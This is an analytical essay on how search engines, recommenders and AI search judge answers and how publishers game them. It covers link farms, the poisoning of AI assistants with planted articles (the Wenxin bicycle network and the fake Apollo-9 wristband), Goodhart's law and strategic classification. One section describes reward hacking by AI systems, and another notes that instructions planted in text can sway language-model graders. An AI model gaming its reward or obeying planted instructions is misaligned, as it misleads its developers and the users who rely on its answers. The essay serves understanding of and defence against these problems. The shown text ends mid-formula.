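# The arms race between algorithms that rank answers and the people who game them

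## How algorithms judge which answer is good, and how people game them

Search engines, recommender systems, automated scorers and AI assistants choose among items on a user's behalf. They rank or select by features that a computer can measure, such as the words on a page or the links pointing to it, because they cannot directly measure whether an answer is true or useful to the person asking. People who gain when their items are chosen study those features and produce more of them. The operators then change the algorithm, and those people adapt again. This contest began with the commercial web search engines of the 1990s and now extends to AI assistants that read web pages and write a single answer.

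In October 2026, researchers asked Wenxin, the AI assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, to rank brands of road bike. In two of three runs, Wenxin described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" and named one brand as king. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the phrase to a network of accounts on Chinese content platforms. Since June 2024, 188 of these accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, 896 of them rankings. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Google's AI Overviews, given the same question, named an established rival as king and attributed the first brand's "king" label to commercial promotion.

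The researchers inferred, but did not prove, that the brand paid for the articles. The only articles they know were paid for are two they ordered themselves for a fictitious company. They counted other accounts as part of the network because they posted for several unrelated clients, copied one another's titles, or published batches of articles about one client on the same day. No one tested the bicycles, so they may be excellent.

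A television demonstration in March 2026 removed that last doubt by using a product that did not exist. An industry insider invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing", for the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster, and used commercial software to spread reviews of it. According to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, two AI models began recommending the wristband within hours, based on little more than a dozen articles. China Media Project (2026) reports that several platforms were recommending it three days later. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, points out that the broadcast did not name the two chatbots. ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. This single staged test shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

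### The user, the publisher and the platform

Each case involves a user, a publisher and a platform. The user wants quality, meaning an answer that is true, relevant and useful. The publisher is anyone whose content or record the algorithm scores and who gains from a high score, including the bicycle maker and any agency writing for it. The platform, here Baidu, runs the algorithm and can change it.

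A platform cannot have people check everything. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the people who grade its search results, says that "humans could never individually rate each page on the open web". For a long time, software was also bad at understanding text. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines* reproduces court text quoting an internal Google document on "our inability to understand documents". Google worked around this by watching how people reacted to results, especially which ones they clicked.

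Platforms therefore rely on signals, measurable features that stand in for quality, and on a scoring rule, which turns signals into a rank, a score or a choice of sources. A trial document that the US Department of Justice released from its antitrust case against Google gives the rough form of one such rule. Google built its top-level signals by taking the logarithm of each raw signal, weighting it and adding up:

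top-level signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

Here x is the amount of a raw signal and w is its weight. Google also designed each signal to affect ranking in only one direction. If more of x helps, a publisher who raises x moves up whether or not the page has improved. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 units to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each extra unit helps less but still helps.

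Gaming means raising the signals an algorithm uses to judge an answer without raising the answer's quality to match. People disagree about which practices count. Few would object to a publisher rewriting a confusing page, which improves both the page and its signals. Tang and colleagues follow a Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, under which an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate. A reader who cares only about accuracy would not object to such an article.

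### What Google asks its human raters

Google's guidelines for raters are the most detailed public statement of what a large platform means by a good result. The current edition, dated 11 September 2025, is 182 pages long. According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), about 16,000 people, all employed by outside vendors, were applying the guidelines when Google last published a figure, in 2023. These raters give two kinds of grade.

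Page Quality concerns the page itself. The rater works out what the page is for, and grades it Lowest if that purpose is harmful or deceptive. Otherwise the grade depends on how well the page achieves its purpose, on a scale that rises through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps between. Google tells raters to look for effort, originality, and talent or skill in the main content, and for accuracy where the page gives information. They also weigh the experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness behind the page. They must research the reputation of the site and its authors, and should believe reputable independent sources over the site's account of itself when the two conflict.

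The Needs Met scale rates how well a result fits a query, from Fails to Meet up to Fully Meets. The top grade is for queries with one clear target, such as the Amazon website for [amazon]. No page can earn it for [knitting], because some people want patterns and others want videos. For most queries, the highest possible grade is Highly Meets, and many pages can earn it.

The question "Which road bike is best?" has no single right answer either. For such queries, Google rates results more favourably if they represent the opinions and experience of real people. This standard is sensible but easy to imitate. The accounts in the bicycle network took names that suggested news outlets or experts, although the median network account on Bilibili, one of the platforms involved, had nine followers. A rater with only a few minutes per page might not notice this.

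Google uses the grades largely for side-by-side tests, in which a rater compares results from the current system with results from a proposed change. It does not use them to place pages in the results. Rijo counts 124,942 side-by-side tests in 2023, when Google made 4,781 changes to search. Google also pools grades into an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100 to measure the whole system. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a court that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. An average this coarse can hide serious failures on the narrow queries where niche brands compete.

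Grades also affect ranking less directly, as training data. A trial slide from the US Department of Justice (2023) lists ranking models that Google fine-tuned on rating data, including RankBrain and DeepRank. Another model, RankEmbedBERT, was trained on documents, queries, click logs and ratings. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller wrote that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", which is therefore correct but incomplete. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site that reported the remark, countered that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. Raters apply that description in thousands of hurried judgements, and models learn patterns from those judgements. A publisher can exploit a mismatch at either step.

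### From repeated words to link farms

The signals that algorithms use to judge answers have changed several times, and publishers have adapted to each change. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages or links so that pages rank higher in search results, whether by permitted or forbidden methods.

Early algorithms ranked pages by matching words. The antitrust document describes Google's traditional approach as similar to Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, and each repetition adds less than the one before. Publishers responded with keyword stuffing, which means repeating words that users were likely to type. Repeating a word takes no effort, so matching words soon became a poor way to judge a page.

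Links looked harder to fake, because they came from other people. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, built their search engine in the late 1990s around PageRank, which treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves have many. The score of a page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + … + PR(qₖ)/L(qₖ)]

Here q₁ to qₖ are the pages that link to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its vote equally among the pages it links to. The constant d is usually 0.85. PageRank is proportional to how often a person would land on p if they clicked random links 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

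Suppose three pages link to an honest page, and each has a score of 2 and four outgoing links. Each passes on 2/4 = 0.5, so the honest page scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.425. A rival page with no links to it scores 0.15. Its owner then creates ten empty pages whose only link goes to the rival. No page links to the empty pages, so each scores the minimum of 0.15 and passes all of it on. The rival's score rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × (10 × 0.15) = 1.425, the same as the honest page's. With twenty empty pages, it would score 2.70.

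This is a link farm. It works because the formula gives every page at least 0.15, even if no other page links to it, and pages are easy to create. Actual operations were more elaborate. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research on link-spam networks, private blog networks and compromised websites. Google still uses PageRank, but in a reduced role. According to posts about a September 2025 court ruling, collected by Search Engine Roundtable, it is one component of Google's quality score, and most of the quality signal comes from the page itself.

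That shift favoured another response, writing content for search traffic. Publishers find out what people search for and produce pages to match, whether or not they have anything to add. Since January 2025, Google's rater guidelines have defined three versions of this, all of which its spam policy forbids. Scaled content abuse is mass-producing pages with little value to readers. Expired domain abuse is buying a lapsed web address to inherit its standing, and site reputation abuse is placing material on a respected site to benefit from its rank. In the last two, publishers acquire someone else's signals, which can be easier than building their own.

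### How AI search writes an answer

AI search retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT search that October. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of producing or changing content so that AI search cites it or repeats its claims. The term predates both launches; *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a November 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues.

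The system first rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries and fetches matching pages. In a sample of five million such queries from April 2026, ChatGPT issued 2.1 per prompt and added the word "best" to 15% of them. The format of the bicycle network's articles suits such searches. Of the ranking and recommendation titles that its main Bilibili accounts posted in 2026, 63% promised a top-ten or similar list, and about half included the year. Such articles grew from 16% of the accounts' promotional output in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

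Next the system ranks the retrieved pages and selects a few to pass to the language model. In one set of ChatGPT conversations that Rijo cites, only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages earned a citation. A publisher can influence selection by choosing where to publish. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI search services and found that the twenty most-cited sites took between 20.5% and 70.8% of each service's citations. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites, and found low or medium barriers on 15 of them. As with site reputation abuse, an article posted this way benefits from its host's reputation, even though no editor may have read it.

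The model then writes the answer, and here the wording of a page matters. Aggarwal and colleagues gave a model the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one source at a time. Adding quotations raised that source's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. Marketers often quote the first result as a 40% gain in visibility. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, objects that every source in the test was already in front of the model. The chance of a citation is a product:

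P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, given that it is retrieved)

The experiment measured only something close to the second factor. A rewrite that doubles that factor barely helps a page the system hardly ever retrieves.

Finally, the system attaches citations, which let a user check the answer against its sources. Citations offer less protection when a publisher has planted the sources. For example, Wenxin's hierarchy of bicycle makers did appear in the pages it cited.

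### Other systems with the same structure

Video and shopping sites use clicks, viewing time and purchases to choose what to recommend, and the publisher is whoever made the video or sells the product. Shopping sites also use review scores to estimate how satisfied past customers were, but sellers can buy fake reviews. Similarly, app makers have paid people to install their apps to raise their store rankings. In credit scoring, the "publisher" is a loan applicant, the signals are items in a financial record, and quality is the likelihood of repayment. Paying down a credit card just before applying may make an applicant a safer borrower or only make them look like one.

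Language models now also grade essays, search results and the output of other models. Unlike algorithms that count links, they read the content, but their grades are still a stand-in for quality. Liu and colleagues cite research in which adding query words to a text, or instructions to treat it as relevant, changed a model's judgement of its relevance.

### Four views and five questions

Writers on the subject give four accounts of why the contest continues and whether it can end.

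- Nobody can specify quality completely, so any signal that a platform rewards will part from quality once publishers aim at it, a pattern that goes by the name of Goodhart's law.
- Better scoring rules can make real quality the best strategy, by raising the cost of faking: what a publisher must spend to raise a signal without the quality it stands for.
- Profit keeps the contest going, and it will last as long as gaming, or tolerating it, pays better than stopping.
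- The platform decides what counts as gaming, so the contest is partly about who has the power to draw that line.

These views differ on five questions. Does competition between publishers settle into an equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by being the only one to change strategy, or does it cycle endlessly? Does gaming make answers worse, or do publishers sometimes improve their pages while trying to rank higher? Are AI systems that read the content harder to fool than systems that count words and links? Does keeping the scoring rule secret protect users, or does it mainly hurt honest publishers? Have penalties, takedowns and laws reduced gaming, or only changed its form?

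## The view that the contest cannot end because quality cannot be fully specified

Some writers think the contest is permanent because no platform can compute quality. A platform that closes one gap between its signals and what users want leaves others open, and publishers will look for them.

### Optimization by proxy

Alexandros Marinos, then a doctoral student, applied this argument to Google in 2010 and called the pattern "optimization by proxy". The proxy is a signal that takes less computing to measure than quality would. Marinos's first example was a newly hatched herring gull, which pecks at its mother's beak to be fed. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that chicks respond more strongly to a long red stick with painted stripes than to a real gull. The chick's rule is crude but reliable, because nobody in the nest gains by deceiving it.

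Links once had the same advantage. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presented PageRank as "effectively measuring the human interest and attention" that pages receive. That was plausible while people mostly made links for readers. Link farms appeared once site owners learned that Google counted links.

Marinos gave two reasons why platforms tend to fall behind. First, signals that take little computing are usually easy to fake. A computer can count links quickly because it ignores almost everything else about a page, and a publisher can leave out whatever the computer ignores. Second, publishers can spend more effort on each page. If a platform spends one second of computing on each of ten billion pages, it uses about 317 years of computing, but a publisher who works on a single page for three hours has still spent about 10,000 times as long on it as the platform has.

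Marinos concluded that platforms can realistically tackle only the most common and recognisable manipulation. The example in 2010 was Demand Media, which paid about $5 per article and expected its writers to finish five an hour. The articles were original and on topic, so Google's software could not distinguish them from better work. Marinos did grant that platforms have an advantage because they make the final decision and can change the rules without warning.

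Signals that are easy to compute tend to be easy to fake, but there is at least one exception. In a follow-up essay, *Beyond Optimization by Proxy* (2010), Marinos pointed to cryptography, where software can easily check a digital signature but nobody can practically forge one without the owner's key. A signature proves who wrote a page, but this is little evidence of whether the page is right, and nobody has found an equivalent for usefulness.

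### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Marinos's argument is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

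Several different mechanisms fit that wording. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. The regressional variant needs only random error:

signal = quality + noise

The pages with the highest signals are partly good and partly lucky. If quality and noise both follow bell curves around zero and vary equally, a page with a signal of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Any inexact measure overstates the quality of its top pages in this way, but this does little damage. A page with a signal of 2 has an expected quality of only 1, so the user should still choose the page with the higher signal.

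In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Longer product reviews may be more thorough on average, but a rule that ranks by length will favour reviews longer than any the designers studied, and the extra words may be padding. In the causal variant, someone changes the signal directly and quality does not improve. If good medical pages tend to name their authors, a platform that asks every site to name one will get more named authors without improving the advice.

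The adversarial variant involves another party with goals of its own. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) places web search in this category and gives keyword stuffing as the example. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the platform's signal is quality plus X, where X is anything that raises the signal without raising quality. Publishers know the platform will select pages with high signals, so they attach their own message to pages with a high X. This gains them nothing on average across all pages, but it advances their goal among the pages the platform selects, which are the ones people see.

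The platform also gives people a reason to game its rankings, because a high rank brings visitors and visitors bring money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is extremely broad compared with the other three. The objection is fair, since a publisher can exploit noise, push a signal to extremes or change it directly. "Adversarial" identifies who causes the failure, but not how. Still, this category explains the contest because, unlike random noise, publishers adapt when a platform changes its rule. *Metis AI* (2026) uses it to explain what it calls a "non-convergent arms race", in which every solution changes the problem. Adaptation shows that a fixed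 rule will become less effective, but whether the two sides eventually settle depends on the resources each move takes.

### Gaming without intent

Paul Haahr, a long-serving Google search engineer, argued in April 2021 that the contest does not require anyone to set out to deceive. In remarks collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2021), he was responding to a complaint by Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, that platforms reward a behaviour until businesses become too good at it, and then punish it. Haahr compared the process to evolution and wrote that "intent doesn't really matter", because the process happens whenever certain behaviours earn a reward.

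Suppose 1% of recipe pages open with a long personal story, purely because their writers like stories, and a search engine happens to favour long pages. These writers earn more and publish more, and other people copy what seems to succeed, though none of them needs to know anything about the scoring rule. If the ratio of such pages to other recipe pages grows by half each year, they make up 37% of all recipe pages after ten years and 82% after fifteen.

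Haahr expected this with any signal that people who optimise pages come to understand, and he expected the damage to be worse where the method of gaming is far removed from what the signal originally indicated. For example, a platform treats a link as a sign of good reputation, but people can simply buy links. Haahr gave no measurements, but his account makes the claim a matter of degree rather than an absolute. If publishers can raise a signal only by doing something close to good work, the signal may decay slowly.

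### The same rule with worse results

Marinos also put the argument in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Quality tends to cause links, so the platform infers quality from links. That inference weakens when something else also starts to cause links.

Imagine 1,000 pages, of which 200 (20%) are good. A signal gives a high score to 80% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that a high-scoring page is good is:

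P(good | high score) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 67%

If gaming then lifts the bad pages' rate from 10% to 55%, the chance falls to 27%, although the platform has not changed its rule. Publishers can do similar harm without gaming the signal. Marinos noted that the share of good pages is shifting, and large numbers of cheap pages will lower it. The table shows these cases and two more, in which the platform responds with a second signal that is as accurate as the first was before the gaming and errs independently of it.

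| Situation | Good pages that score high | Bad pages that score high | Chance that a high-scoring page is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| Publishers game the signal | 160 of 200 | 440 of 800 | 27% |
| Publishers add 2,400 bad pages without gaming the signal | 160 of 200 | 320 of 3,200 | 33% |
| Publishers do both | 160 of 200 | 1,760 of 3,200 | 8% |
| Publishers game the first signal, and the platform requires a high score on a second | 128 of 200 | 44 of 800 | 74% |
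| Publishers game both signals | 128 of 200 | 242 of 800 | 35% |

The second signal more than offsets the damage until publishers learn to game it. Even then, two gamed signals work somewhat better than one, with a 35% chance that a page making the cut is good, compared with 27%. However, 72 good pages now miss the cut, up from 40. Honest publishers could try to protect themselves by optimising too, but that would barely help users. If every good page scored high on the first signal while bad pages gamed it, the chance would be 200 in 640, or 31%.

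### When a stand-in is safe to maximise

Marinos and Haahr argued from what they had seen on the web. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked a mathematical version of the question, which was when someone can maximise a stand-in with no risk of making the real outcome worse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the stand-in that the system receives.

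Two rewards are "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is "unhackable", and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but it will never prefer a worse result to a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic (true value 1) to a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Leaving things out is safe here as long as everything omitted is worth no more in total than any single thing included.

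That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Under the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans just the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 in both proxy and true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 in proxy reward but 1.4 in true reward, so the proxy ranks the much worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small adjustment around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change will raise one and lower the other. Restricting the system to nearly optimal policies does not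 help, because that set also leaves room for small adjustments.

For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the impossibility result by a different argument and adds a minor condition that the finite result had left out. But a platform could not easily use the finite result, because the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the platform doesn't have.

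Both theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and one learner in a fixed environment. Publishers can vary a page in countless small ways, which resembles the large set of policies, but they are many separate parties, so the proofs do not cover them. The definition is also very strict, because one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if the difference is tiny or the system would never find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a related problem, errors in an AI system's model of its environment, and shows that ignoring small disagreements can restore a guarantee, provided the model is accurate and the system plans only a short way ahead.

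When AI models raise their reward without doing what their developers wanted, they exploit the same kind of gap as publishers do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a consequence of optimising capable models against imperfect evaluators. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the research much as Haahr might, describing the gap as a property of the proxy that does not depend on the optimiser's intent. The main difference is that a developer can stop training early or restrict what the model may do, as Skalse and colleagues recommend, whereas a platform cannot retrain publishers or tell them when to stop. A platform also faces many publishers at once, and, as *CHASE* (2026) emphasises, each round of adaptation changes the pages that everyone else must compete with.

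### A gap that may not pay

These arguments show that some gap between signal and quality will remain, but not that exploiting it will stay profitable. A publisher motivated by money will game a signal only if the expected gain from a higher rank exceeds the cost of faking the signal plus the expected cost of any penalty. A platform could therefore have little gaming even if the gap never closes.

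In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an AI agent will neglect the parts of quality that its evaluation leaves out. They assume that quality has several parts, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort and responds to the evaluation. Their model adapts one from 1991, in which the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort towards tasks an employer can measure.

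In the same model, suppose a publisher has 100 hours to divide between clarity, which the platform measures, and accuracy, which it does not. Both matter equally to users, and each improves with the square root of the hours spent on it. Users do best with 50 hours on each, for a total quality of 14.1. A publisher who cares equally about rank and readers spends 80 hours on clarity and 20 on accuracy, and total quality falls by 5%. If rank accounts for 90% of the publisher's motivation, accuracy gets one hour and quality falls by 23%. The theorem guarantees a loss, but its size depends on the publisher's motivation. The model also assumes that effort on the measured part produces real quality, which favors publishers because some of that effort, such as buying links, produces none.

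*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises research on when selecting by a flawed measure stops helping. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, choosing the highest scores keeps turning up better items. As extreme errors become more common, further selection becomes useless and eventually harmful. Researchers have proved this only for particular families of distributions, but it suggests how gaming affects a ranking, because publishers add extreme errors when they deliberately create pages with high signals and little quality. A platform that removes the worst of these pages can keep its ranking useful even if its signals never fully capture quality.

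How bad a result must be to count as a failure depends partly on the definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say that reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a baseline policy. By that standard, the gamed signal in the table (27%) passes if the baseline is picking a page at random (20%) but fails if the baseline is the same ranking before gaming (67%).

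Goodhart helped show that his own law has exceptions. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model people who alter their data at a known cost in order to change a prediction. For some kinds of cost, the designer can make the prediction manipulation-proof by testing each candidate rule on the data as people would alter it in response to that rule. This result depends heavily on knowing the cost, and a platform rarely knows what a fake review or a planted article costs each publisher. The model belongs to wider research on strategic classification, the design of scoring rules for people who will respond to them. Researchers in that field have found that defence weakens as gaming comes to resemble quality.

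Marinos conceded that as a platform adds checks, its signal may move closer to quality, until publishers have to imitate quality so well that "sufficiently advanced spam is indistinguishable from content". Marinos thought this would require unlimited computing power, and that a platform with that much could judge quality directly. Computing has become far cheaper since 2010, and language models can now read every page they cite, so the concession matters more now.

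A publisher who is forced to write a clear and complete recipe has written a good one, whatever the motive, but a clear and complete review of the Apollo-9, the wristband that did not exist, is only a better fake. A platform can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is clear, but not whether someone tested a product. The view that the contest cannot end is strongest for claims of testing, which a platform can check only by finding evidence outside the page.

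### Signals that publishers barely control

A signal that publishers do not produce is one source of outside evidence. Deepak P and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier work on Goodhart's law, which is to choose a simple measure that adversaries can control as little as possible. They prefer this to keeping the measure secret, which they expect to fail against many intelligent adversaries.

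User behaviour is an obvious candidate for a ranking signal that is hard to game. Most people who click on a result, or return to the search page in frustration, have no stake in who ranks first, and they greatly outnumber manipulators. Marinos agreed in *Beyond Optimization by Proxy* that activity records make Google harder to game.

Publishers can fake users, though. A thousand false visits would be about 1% of the total on a query that people make 100,000 times a month, but would outnumber real visits five to one on a query that people make 200 times a month. Marinos also expected better monitoring to drive out amateurs, which would make gaming more lucrative for the remaining operators, who have networks of hijacked computers and hacked sites. Even genuine clicks are an imperfect measure of quality, because publishers write the titles that attract them and a satisfied reader may have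 believed something false.

Links also seemed to be outside publishers' control until they became valuable. Any signal that seems beyond their control today may seem so partly because nobody has yet had a reason to manipulate it.

Marinos preferred to let each person or community decide whom to trust, which leaves no single signal worth capturing, much as one virus rarely defeats every immune system in a population. Marinos admitted that applying this to search would be "less than straightforward". It also requires the many sources to be real. The 188 accounts that promoted one bicycle brand looked like separate sources, and Baidu's assistant repeated their claim. This approach will protect users only if a convincing new source costs more to create than it can earn.

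## The view that better scoring rules can make real quality the best strategy

Some economists and computer scientists think platforms should deal with gaming by predicting how publishers will respond to each possible scoring rule and choosing the one that works best after they have responded. On this view, many scoring rules fail because their designers fitted them to data from before anyone had a reason to fake it. Governments reason similarly when they set a tax rate, allowing for changes in what people earn, buy or declare. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, generalises this reasoning. It starts from the outcome a designer wants and works back to rules that will produce it when everyone acts in their own interest.

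### A game in which the platform moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit promising children. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books looks like a useful signal. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school counts them can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

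The paper models this as a game between a "Jury", which corresponds to the platform, and a "Contestant", which corresponds to the publisher. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may then change their features, at a cost that both players know. The payoffs are:

Jury's payoff = probability that f(x′) = h(x)

Contestant's payoff = f(x′) − c(x, x′)

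Here x stands for the Contestant's true features, x′ for the features they show after any gaming, and c for the cost of changing one into the other. The published rule's decision is f and the correct decision is h, with 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Jury wants to judge people by their true features but sees only the ones they show. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player commits to a move before the other responds. The Jury should therefore compare rules by their accuracy after the Contestant has reacted.

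Suppose that candidates deserve to pass a test if their true score is at least 60. Passing is worth 1 to each candidate and each faked point takes away 0.1, so candidates will fake up to 10 points if that lets them pass (assuming they go ahead even when they would only break even). If the pass mark is 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes. If the platform raises the mark to 70, only those with a true score of 60 or more pass, although those below 70 still fake points to do so.

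The platform can solve this example because it knows the cost of faking, and because that cost has a simple form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost "separable" if it depends only on a value attached to the starting point and a value attached to the end point. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of the extra books. For separable costs, they give a fast method that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule in that case is always a threshold, like the pass mark. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

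Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the cost of faking as the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. For example, removing a harmful link from a message written to spread it would defeat the message's purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong and gaming was slight. The reviews were real, but the spammers' responses came from the model, so the test could not show whether actual spammers would behave as predicted.

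### When some people can fake more cheaply

The pass mark of 70 works only if faking a point costs every candidate the same. If the costs differ, the test partly measures how good candidates are at faking. For example, a candidate whose cost is 0.05 a point can fake 20 points and get in with a true score of 50, while one whose cost is 0.2 a point can fake only five and is shut out with a true score of 62.

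Moving the pass mark does not solve this. Suppose half the candidates pay 0.05 for each point they fake, half pay 0.2, and the platform cannot tell them apart. The right mark would be 80 for the first group and 65 for the second. At 65, candidates in the first group can pass with true scores as low as 45. At 80, candidates in the second group need a true score of 75. Any mark from 65 to 80 gives wrong decisions for ranges of true scores that add up to 15 points across the two groups, so the platform can only choose between admitting more people who should fail and rejecting more who should pass.

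Correct decisions can also be expensive for the candidates who deserve to pass. When faking costs everyone 0.1 a point and the pass mark is 70, a candidate with a true score of 60 must spend 1 on faking, which is all that passing is worth. A candidate at 65 must spend 0.5. Neither would have spent anything at a mark of 60. If the true scores of deserving candidates are spread evenly between 60 and 100, a quarter of them have to fake, at an average cost of 0.5 each. Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt studied this burden in a 2019 paper, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. A platform that counts only its own mistakes would overlook the burden, because it now makes none. On the web, a good small shop would bear it if it had to hire an SEO agency just to keep the rank it deserves.

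### Effort that improves a page and effort that only fakes it

In these examples, every change a candidate makes is fake. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), distinguished gaming from effort that improves the outcome. An exam can encourage both. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) that an exam may lead students to study and learn something useful, in which case the examiner wants them to respond to the rule. The platform's task is then to choose a rule under which improving is the easiest way to score well.

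Whether such a rule exists depends on what fakes cost. Imagine a search engine that scores recipe pages on how detailed they are and how often readers return. A publisher can spend an hour of work, or the same amount of money, in three ways:

| Use of an hour or its cost | Gain in detail | Gain in return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Test the recipe and correct it | 2 | 3 |
| Pad the page with extra text | 4 | 0 |
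| Buy fake return visits | 0 | 5 |

If the platform scores only detail, padding earns the most, and if it scores only return visits, fake visits earn the most. Scoring a mixture of the two can make honest testing the best strategy, even though publishers can fake both signals. For example, if each return visit counts for 0.8 points and each unit of detail for 1, testing earns 4.4 points, while padding and fake visits earn 4 each.

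Now suppose that fake visits become cheaper, so that an hour's money buys eight. A publisher who spends half an hour on padding and half an hour's money on fake visits gains 2 in detail and 4 in visits, at least as much of both signals as testing would give. Then no choice of weights can make testing the best option, and neither can any other rule under which a higher signal never lowers the score. In a model like this, a platform can find weights that reward improvement as long as no mix of fakes produces as much of every signal as improvement does for the same cost. A rule that worked well can therefore fail when one kind of fake becomes cheaper.

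Some changes neither improve a page nor make it worse. In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2020) entered a program in contests where students edited short texts to rank higher for 15 queries. The program replaced one passage of a text with a passage from a higher-ranked one. Its texts rose further than the students' texts and largely kept their quality. They also did not become less relevant, as the students' texts did. Goren and Tennenholtz consider this legitimate optimisation. But if gaming means raising signals without raising quality, the program was gaming, and the harm would fall on the equally good pages it overtook.

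### Giving manipulable data less weight

A platform that cannot tell good publishers from fakers can also give less weight to the signals that are faked. *Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, examines this problem. When people differ in how easily they can manipulate a signal, and the observer cannot see who finds it easy, a high signal may reflect high quality or just skill at faking. Frankel and Kartik call this muddling and show that it reduces the information available in a market.

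The size of the loss depends on how heavily the platform uses the signal, because a heavily used signal is more worth faking. In a model from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, each extra unit of faking costs more than the last, and people fake in proportion to the signal's weight:

signal = natural level + weight × ease of faking

Suppose that the natural level is the page's true quality, that quality and ease of faking both have a variance of 1, and that they are unrelated. If the platform subtracts the average amount of faking and gives the signal a weight of w, its average squared error is:

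error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

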